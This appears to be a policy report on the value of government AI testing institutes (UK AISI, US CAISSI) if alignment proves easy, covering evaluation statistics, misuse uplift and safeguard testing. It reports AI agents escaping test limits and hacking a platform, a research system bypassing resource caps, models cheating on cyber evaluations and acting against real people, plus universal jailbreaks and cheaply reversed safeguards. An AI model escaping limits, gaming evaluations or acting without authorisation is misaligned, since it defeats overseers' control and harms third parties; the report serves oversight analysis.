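# What government AI expertise is worth if alignment proves easy

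## What easy alignment means and what governments have built

Several governments employ technical teams to test and study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which both began in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes". Supporters often justify such teams by citing fears of misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developer and operator did not intend.

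Alignment would be easy if that fear were misplaced and ordinary training reliably produced models that do what their operators intend. Officials would then have to decide which of the existing teams' functions to keep funding. Easy alignment is an assumption, and there is evidence against it, including an incident in July 2026 when several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the platform Hugging Face. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the minister for AI about the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). This report makes the assumption anyway to find out how much of the case for these teams depends on models disobeying their operators.

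### Obedience and good values

Alignment here means that a model does what its operator intends. The operator is whoever puts the model to work, whether a bank, a ministry or someone at home with a downloaded copy. The intention need not be good, so an aligned model will help a fraudster write to pensioners just as it will help a hospital schedule operations. A model with good values would refuse the fraudster. It might also refuse a lawful order it judged wrong, which would make it less aligned by this definition.

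An obedient model also follows what people intend, which can differ from what they say. If a manager asks for a shorter waiting list, the model does not delete names from it, because the manager plainly did not mean that. But if the manager wants the number down by any means, the model will lower it, even by deleting names.

It is harder to say whose intentions count when the developer and the operator want different things. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and if alignment is easy, that training should mostly work. But it stops mattering once the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the parameters and train the refusals out. A developer might also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that works against the people who later use the model. Easy alignment offers no protection from this, because the developer intended the behaviour and so the model does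 not count as misaligned.

### Where "easy" falls on the difficulty scale

The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, expanding on an idea from the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI system. Such a system is roughly one powerful enough to remake the economy. Techniques later in the ranking build on earlier ones.

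| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, so long as nobody sets a plainly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful human feedback on the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Human feedback plus simulated feedback from other AI models, to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Supervision of that sort, improved by AI systems that do the research |
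| 6 | Tools that look inside a model for signs of deception |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise from training |
| 9 | A new paradigm to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The easy-alignment world covers levels 1 to 3, where a model's behaviour is good evidence about the model. From level 4 upwards, a model that earns perfect marks from human overseers has probably learned to produce whatever they will approve of, so good marks are no longer good evidence that it is aligned. The scale works well as a label for an assumption, but it isn't a measurement. It is ordinal, so level 6 is harder than level 3 but not necessarily twice as hard, and the essay presents the ordering as one person's attempt, open to correction.

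Things still go wrong at the easy end. A follow-up essay, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes an automated research system whose objective rewarded finishing research but set no limit on resources. The system openly tried to bypass a cap on processor use and download unauthorised software libraries, and people caught it. The essay compares fixing such failures to a high-stakes version of ordinary debugging, in which quick patches, incident reports and regulation are enough, provided progress is slow enough for them to keep up. So "easy" has to mean that careful training works, since careless training can still produce a model that nobody wanted.

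### What the assumption removes and what it leaves

If alignment proved easy, there would be no models that fake good behavior in tests to get released, gather power for their own ends, or sabotage attempts to retrain them. Much of the work governments do to detect or contain such models would lose its purpose, but five dangers would remain.

- Misuse. People can turn obedient models to making weapons, breaking into computers or committing fraud.
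- Badly chosen instructions. The operator gets what they asked for, and it does harm. *Ten Levels* gives the examples of a system told to "improve reported life satisfaction" or to raise one company's stock price. Competition can make the bad choice deliberate, when firms hand decisions to systems that chase crude targets because their rivals have done so. The follow-up essay does not class that as an alignment failure at all, and notes that it can happen at any level of the scale.
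- Accidents. A model can try to do the right thing and get it wrong, through a false belief or a software fault, or because it meets another obedient model working for somebody else.
- Seizure of power. A would-be autocrat has always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, some of whom may refuse. Obedient models don't refuse, so here easy alignment takes away an obstacle.
- Economic disruption. A model that does precisely what an employer intends can still put people out of work, and reliable obedience probably speeds up its adoption.

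*Ten Levels* argues that if transformative AI is coming, the harm people could do with an aligned version does not depend on how hard it was to align. It concludes that misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, and that in easy worlds more resources should go to misuse and to structural, economic and geopolitical problems.

If alignment proves easy, misuse becomes more important only relative to other dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected harm is 80 units from misalignment and 20 from misuse. Easy alignment would cut the 80 to zero, so misuse would go from a fifth of the total to all of it, but it would still be 20 units. A legislator dividing a fixed budget should then shift money towards misuse, but one deciding how large the budget should be has learned only that the total danger has shrunk, and could reasonably spend less overall. The budget should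 be based on how much harm a public team could prevent, which the size of the danger doesn't determine.

The 20 also might not stay at 20. The argument concerns the misuse of aligned systems, and there would be fewer of those if alignment were hard. If alignment is easy, models would follow a criminal's instructions more reliably, and companies with less to fear from their own models may release them sooner. But models would also be more reliable at following a developer's instruction to refuse, and defenders would have better tools. For models that a company runs on its own computers, misuse could rise or fall. An increase looks more likely for open-weight models, because users can strip out their refusals.

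### The four parts of state technical capacity

How much a government can do about the remaining dangers depends on state technical capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access to models and legal authority that let it judge AI systems for itself.

Staff matter because test results are easy to misread. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. A government can get some of this skill from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI on chemistry, a subject the government chose.

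Testing a model takes computing power because its best performance depends on the software around it, and finding the best set-up takes many runs. Testers also need access to the model, preferably before its public release. According to IFP, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattack still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release.

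Legal authority is the power to require a test or to make somebody act on the result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a case in which CAISSI (then still CAISI) lacked it. The agency seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the US government imposed export controls on both in 2026, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to act on them.

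### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI took its present name in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse, which would remain dangerous even if alignment proved easy. The institute's official purpose had shifted towards such risks well before anyone had settled whether alignment is easy.

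The research programme has shifted less. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and conducts and funds research. Of the seven research areas it gives as examples, alignment and control would lose most of their purpose if alignment proved easy. Autonomy would lose some, because it would matter little whether models evade control, but how far they can do AI research by themselves would still matter a good deal. Work on cyber misuse, human influence, societal resilience and safeguards (the measures that stop a model or its users from doing specified harmful things) would carry on much as before.

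The institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported on 21 July that the government had announced it would abolish the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* assigns responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister.

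AISI has no regulatory powers, so its influence rests on access and personal standing. Transformer attributed some of that influence to Jade Leung being both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute can lose such influence when the person who holds it leaves, and Leung has since given up both full-time posts and become vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September.

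### CAISSI and its changes of name

The American centre sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce that has no regulatory powers. It too started as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The acronym gained an extra S in autumn 2026, which fits President Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reports on the order's effects at the US space agency in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

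According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is in slight tension with testing the same companies' products.

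Hardly any of CAISI's work depends on misalignment. The closest thing to an exception is a team that studies reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. If alignment proves easy, CAISI therefore loses much less of its stated purpose than AISI does.

CAISSI is also much smaller. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams, none hiring as of the end of September 2026. In July, Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. This suggests CAISSI employs dozens of people rather than hundreds, on between a sixth and an eighth of AISI's budget.

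The centre formally answers to the director of NIST, but the line of command is shifting. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head at the time. Critics worry that its findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre still publishes guidance, so the same article goes too far in describing it as having stopped publishing its research. Transformer dates a halt to the centre's model assessments to June, but NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, the increase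 in what a person can achieve with a model compared with other available tools.

Unlike both institutes, the EU AI Office has legal authority. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### Counterfactual value

Counterfactual value, which is the benefit of a function minus what others would have provided without it, is a better measure of whether a government should pay for that function than a long list of useful activities. Somebody else might do the same work anyway.

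General capability testing, which measures how well a model reasons or writes code, is a good example. IFP judges that industry already does this very well, and it allots few people to it in its staffing estimates for CAISSI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing how capable each new model is saves a government £10 million a year by preventing bad purchases, and that results from companies and private testers would have saved £9 million of that. The government's own tests then have a counterfactual value of £1 million a year, however good they are, and are worth funding only if they cost less. IFP would still have CAISSI run some tests, partly so that the buyer has a result that did not come from the seller.

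## Checking that alignment really is easy

If alignment is easy, a government can save money by cutting the staff who look for misalignment, but it first needs those staff, or people like them, to find out whether alignment is easy. Good behaviour in ordinary use isn't enough evidence that it is, because from level 4 of the *Ten Levels* scale upwards, a misaligned model can score as highly as an aligned one.

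Whoever checks whether alignment is easy needs technical skill, access to the models and little to gain from the answer. Companies gain from a reassuring answer, and Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, warned against letting them mark their own homework in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But a public institute has a stake too, because its budget is easier to defend if alignment looks hard. Political pressure can also bias the answer, and ABC News reported this concern about CAISSI's ties to the White House. Legislators can limit these biases by making testers publish their pass mark in advance and letting outside scientists repeat the work.

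Even AI developers do not currently vouch that alignment will be easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

### State the predictions first

Before running any tests, the team writes down what results it would expect if alignment is easy and if it is hard. If alignment is easy, ordinary training should produce models that follow their operators' intentions even in situations the training didn't cover. Failures should be rare, look like honest mistakes and stay fixed. If alignment is hard, good behaviour is more likely to break down in unfamiliar situations, and fixing a fault in one place may leave the same fault somewhere else.

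The main choice is how strict the check should be. Requiring zero failures would be unreasonable, because even obedient models have accidents. The tolerable failure rate also depends on the job, since a fault that only annoys someone drafting letters could be disastrous in a system that runs a power grid.

A check of the assumption that alignment is easy fails if no result could count against it. This can easily happen if testers wait until they have seen the failures to decide which were accidents. Before testing, they should agree to count a failure as an accident if the model misread its instructions, and as misalignment if it read them correctly but pursued some other aim.

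### Get access to models and training records

Testers can work with the same access as a customer, sending requests and reading answers. They learn more if they get the model before release, can examine its internal workings and can read its training records. The records matter because the claim that alignment is easy is a claim about how training turns out. If a developer finds that its model deceives users and has to retrain it four times before it passes the tests, ordinary training clearly did not produce the passing model reliably, and nobody could learn that from the final model alone.

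AISI has no power to demand any of this. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company gave the model to American vetting organisations and had never before bypassed AISI. In its launch post, Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still collaborating closely with the company.

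The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. It reversed course in October. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. Pressed on whether the deal would last, he said anyone relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

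AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time as the other model was withheld, so voluntary access has not broken down completely. But a verdict that alignment is easy has to cover all the leading models, because any model left out could be the exception. Under voluntary access, a company or a foreign government can decide which model is left out.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told US senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The chair of a UK Parliament committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a serious incident in July. A legal duty would help, but only partly. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale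 there, and a British law cannot overrule an American export control.

Access has failed when it comes after release, covers a different version from the one customers will use, or leaves out the training records.

### Test, and count what a clean result proves

Next, the team gives the model tasks in which following the operator's intention is harder than doing something else, and counts the failures. The team can write new scenarios or rerun old ones. Writing new ones takes more work, but the team usually learns more from it. Misuse tests are separate, because they measure how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm.

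Suppose a model fails in none of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. So 3,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The table assumes a hypothetical model that carries out 10 million tasks a day.

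| Clean trials | Failure rate still allowed | Failures a day still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower, even zero. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A team that writes 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times has run 3,000 trials. But if the model responds to a scenario the same way every time, only 100 of those trials are independent, and the ceiling is 3%. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. A tester who reports many trials without explaining how they differ has probably overstated the result.

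### Look for evidence against the assumption

A team that has spent months on a test tends to believe the result, so other people should try to disprove it. They can go through incident reports, training records and customers' complaints, or build situations that the first team didn't think of. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published work like this on when and why models sometimes act against users' intentions. Stan notes that its testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. These findings are evidence against alignment being easy, but they aren't decisive, because some of the behaviour may be accidental and ordinary fixes would cure it.

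How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often a model would pass if alignment were hard. Take an official who starts out at 50%, and assume for illustration that models pass the tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. After a pass, the probability that alignment is easy is

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 ÷ 0.775, or about 61%.

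Months of testing have moved the official's estimate by 11 points. If better tests cut the 60% to 20%, a pass would raise the estimate to 0.475 ÷ 0.575, or about 83%. If models would pass 95% of the time either way, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%, however impressive it looks. A failure on the better tests would be much more informative than a pass, lowering the estimate to about 6%.

Running the same test again doesn't help much. Three independent passes on the weaker test would raise the probability to 80%, but repeat runs would not be independent, because whatever let a misaligned model pass the first time would probably let it pass again. Money is better spent on a test that misaligned models are less likely to pass.

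Nobody knows whether the true figure is 60% or 20%. Testers can get a rough idea by asking a separate team to train some models with deliberate faults, then counting how many the tests miss. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the count is likely to make the tests look better than they are. Still, if testers miss most of the planted faults, their clean results are weak evidence that a model has no faults.

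### Repeat the check for each generation

A pass applies only to the models tested, not to future ones. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 29 November 2026 that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no dependable evidence shows they will be good enough for much more powerful models. Burnham published the letter the next day, and The Straits Times quoted it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

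In the letter, as quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), De Zoete and Burnikell said that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. That is a reason to repeat the check on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a warning sign.

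The letter reports a lack of evidence, which doesn't show that alignment is hard, and it comes from an institute with an interest in being needed. But a lack of evidence is enough reason for a government not to treat easy alignment as established. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports a similar view from Hubinger, who considers the risk from current models low but worries about their more powerful successors.

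Checks can go out of date quickly. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If the length doubles every eight months, a model released a year after a check could handle tasks nearly three times as long. If it doubles every five, they could be more than five times as long. These figures measure ability and are not direct evidence about obedience, but they show how much next year's model may differ from the one that passed.

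The government also has to decide what counts as a new generation. Version numbers are a poor guide, since companies pick them for marketing reasons. A sensible rule is a short check for every release and a full one whenever a model's abilities jump or its developer changes the training method. The procedure is failing if officials cite an old result for a new model, or if checks take longer than the gap between releases. To address the second problem, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of models so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

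### When checking could shrink

A check is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment work costs £40 million a year and prevents £200 million of harm a year if alignment is hard, but none if it is easy. Cutting the work makes sense once the probability that alignment is hard drops below 40 ÷ 200, or 20%.

A pass on the weaker tests leaves that probability at 39%, so the government should keep the work going, as it should after a failure. Because the weaker tests can't change the decision, they are worth nothing for this purpose. A pass on the better tests leaves the probability at 17%, which is low enough to justify cutting the work. Averaged over passes and failures, the better tests are worth about £3 million a year, and a perfect test would be worth £20 million, because half the time it would free the whole £40 million.

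The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm. If hard alignment would cost £2 billion a year instead of £200 million, the government should not cut until the probability of hard alignment is below 2%, and even the better tests would leave it far above that.

A government could reasonably reduce its checking after several consecutive generations of models had passed tests that reliably catch planted faults, provided the training records showed no long history of repairs and outside teams had reached the same result. It could cut research into controlling disobedient models first. A small group should stay to test each new generation and maintain the access agreements, because a government that had dismissed all its testers would need a long time to replace them if a later model failed.

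### Does this bring misalignment back in?

A sceptic could object that counting this check as a benefit contradicts the report's premise. If alignment is easy, the check will find no problems, so valuing it means reintroducing a risk that the premise excludes.

The sceptic is right that if alignment is easy, the check prevents no harm from misaligned models. But it lets officials stop paying for protection they don't need and spend the money on countering misuse or anything else. They can't do that on the mere assumption that alignment is easy. Similarly, a survey of a sound house prevents no collapse, but it means the buyer no longer has to set money aside for one.

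The objection does limit what supporters of these institutes can claim. The check is valuable because governments are uncertain whether alignment is easy, so its value falls as their confidence grows and would be zero for a government that was already sure. A budget should list the check on its own line, and nobody should add its value to that of functions that would remain useful even if alignment were known to be easy.

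### What others would do without government testers

Companies would keep testing their own models, because customers don't want products that ignore instructions, and would probably catch the common failures. They have less reason to look for rare failures that mainly hurt other people, or to publish what they find. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* observed that developers' safety research has "no common standard in quality or consistency". Independent evaluators such as METR would add scrutiny where companies give them access.

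Ordinary agencies would mostly have to take the results on trust. A bank regulator can ask whether a lender has tested its AI system, but it can't easily judge whether 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 100. It could hire consultants, though the people with the right skills often work for the developers too. Others would therefore do most of the testing, but a government would still need a few people of its own who can rerun a sample of the tests, read the training records and advise ministers on whether the evidence is good enough to justify a cut.

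## Testing obedient models for help with weapons and cyberattacks

Even if the checks pass and alignment is easy, an obedient model will help operators who want to do harm unless its developer's restrictions prevent it. Those restrictions can fail even when training works as the developer hoped.

A harmful request often looks like a harmless one, which is part of the difficulty. A chemist developing a medicine and a poisoner may need the answer to the same question, and a model given only the question can't tell them apart. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological AI models, which work with data such as protein sequences, cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

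A government therefore needs to know how much uplift a model gives and, separately, how hard its safeguards are to bypass. A model with high uplift and strong safeguards may be safe enough to offer through a website but dangerous to release with open weights.

### Choose a threat and a baseline

Testers first decide whose misuse worries them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the actor, the tools that actor already has and the bottleneck the model removes. For example, testers should ask whether the model gets people with a biology degree past a laboratory step that most of them now fail. The broader question of whether it could help with biological weapons is too vague to test.

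The team's main choice is whether to test how much the model helps novices or experts. There are far more novices, but experts start much closer to success, and a test on novices will miss a model that helps only experts. The team makes a mistake at this step if it picks a threat because a question set for it already exists.

Tests also need a baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This comparison is fair for deciding whether to withhold Beam, because a would-be attacker could download another model instead, but it can hide a growing danger. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, and each new open-weight model raises that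 chance by two percentage points. Every developer could truthfully report a small increase, but after five models the chance would have doubled to 20%.

Testers should compare a model with the best open-weight alternative to see whether restricting it would help, and with no AI at all to see how much extra protection the country now needs.

### Measure the uplift

An inexpensive way to estimate uplift is to ask the model questions, as in DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test from Scale AI and CAISSI. According to FedScoop, Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which typically got around 50% of the questions right, while the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use, meaning that the answer could be used for good or harm. They didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. *Introducing DualChem*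 (Sehwag, 2026) explains that government specialists helped set the test's scope and question categories. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't be trained on them.

DualChem is useful for comparing models and finding gaps in their refusals, but it is a weak measure of real uplift. A score of 67% doesn't show how well a person would have done without the model, or whether that person could turn a correct answer into a result in a laboratory. Answering a dual-use question isn't necessarily wrong either, because most people who ask probably have honest reasons. Question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, although the hardest ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

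A controlled trial measures more directly how much a model helps with a dangerous task. Testers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how many succeed at a harmless stand-in for the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, includes a similar comparison. The odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for a virology task were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

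Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance. The effect depends on where people start:

| Chance with the internet alone | Chance if the odds rise 4.7-fold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

An official who hears "4.7 times" should ask for both percentages. Writing instructions is only one step, but AISI reported that novices with a model can also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't prove that the model was the cause, because the most determined people may have used it most.

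Trials are slow, and small ones are imprecise. In a hypothetical trial with 120 volunteers, half use the model. If 15 of the 60 with the model succeed and 6 of the 60 without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28. That could mean a minor problem or a serious one. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many volunteers.

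Cyber tests are easier to repeat because the model can do the work itself. In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model whose hacking skills had led Anthropic to restrict its release. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts, against 16 for the next-best model.

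A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the newer version would have a lead at least that large about 18% of the time by chance if the two were equally good. But it also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was better.

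These results show what Mythos can do to a weak target. The attacks began with access to the network, no one was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Epoch AI records a sceptical argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage, but the ability may still be dangerous, since safeguards and hurried repairs by defenders could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

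A cyber test can't distinguish well between leading models when they all score near the top. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of AISI's longest individual tasks, even with a tight limit on computing. Testers should also read the records of each run, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating may inflate a model's score.

### Test the safeguards

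Testers then act as attackers and measure how long they take to get past the safeguards. They also need a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it could do if the safeguards failed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose.

By December 2025, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in every system it had tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. In a separate comparison, a well-defended closed model took five hours and an open-weight model 20 minutes. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and the developer's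 effort to defend them mattered most. Outside testing can expose a developer that has made little effort, which is a point in its favour.

A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break would stop an idle novice but not a patient team, and it would stop nobody once someone has published the method. Testers should report how many hours they spent and how skilled the attackers were, because failing to break a safeguard in one afternoon is very weak evidence that it is secure.

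In October 2026 AISI and its partners published two studies of biological tools, where refusals don't help. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data. The models were worse at tasks involving viruses and about as good at everything else, and the effect was greater in larger models. But further training restored the lost ability even in the largest model, for about $80 in computing costs.

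Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested another safeguard, keeping a tool's code private. They gave AI coding agents the training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip and either a summary or the full text of the paper describing the tool. For two of three tools, the best attempts matched or beat the original on the chosen measure. Attempts cost about $13 on average for one of these tools and $19 for the other. No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, and one looked up known protein structures instead. The agents may have memorised some published code, and a copy that matches a tool on one measure may not do everything the tool does. Still, keeping code private protects a tool less than a developer might assume.

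In both studies, anyone trying to get round the safeguard would have needed the right data. Governments may get more protection from controlling access to the most dangerous biological data than from either safeguard alone.

### Report the results and retest after release

The developer should get the full details early enough to repair the safeguards before release. Ministers and security agencies need a judgement about who could now do what, and how soon. The public report has to leave out anything that would help an attacker, but if it leaves out too much, defenders won't know what to fix.

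Testers repeat the work after release. Mythos Preview's results jumped with a new version of the same model, and AISI noted that big gains do not always require a new release. Users also give models more computing power and better software, and outsiders find new jailbreaks.

### The voluntary American framework

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

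An executive order signed on 2 June added a framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by August, on schedule, and was discussing next steps. The government invites developers to take part but cannot compel them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the testing works. Security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside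 check. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Secrecy is useful here because publishing a threshold could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, but it also means an error could go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. This seems sensible, since it would keep the tests secret, though it would add time and cost.

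Thirty days is probably enough to test a model on simulated cyberattacks, but it is short for recruiting volunteers and running a controlled trial. A government that wanted to finish biology tests in the same time would need its volunteers and baseline results ready in advance.

### What a state can add

Companies can write test questions and attack their own safeguards, but they generally don't know what intelligence services know about real weapons programmes and hostile hackers. A tester who doesn't know which step has defeated past attempts may spend months testing a step that was never the obstacle. NIST's agreements allow classified testing, and specialists from across government contribute through a joint task force. DualChem suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which a few officials guide a test that a company builds.

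A government can also authorise experiments that might get a private tester prosecuted, such as work with dangerous pathogens or attacks on systems that other people own. Legislators could reduce this advantage by licensing private testers. Legal permission doesn't make a test safe, though. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in 2026. Any budget for such tests has to include containment.

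The last advantage is direct contact with people who can act on the results. This matters because finding a new danger makes no one safer unless someone fixes the problem. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on how to protect themselves.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Sometimes the company makes the discovery and officials have to judge it. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers,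 were unaffected.

Officials could not take the announcement on trust, because the companies had something to gain from both parts of it. A dramatic discovery advertises a company's model, and a calming statement protects its reputation. Outsiders could not check either part while the methods stayed secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat.

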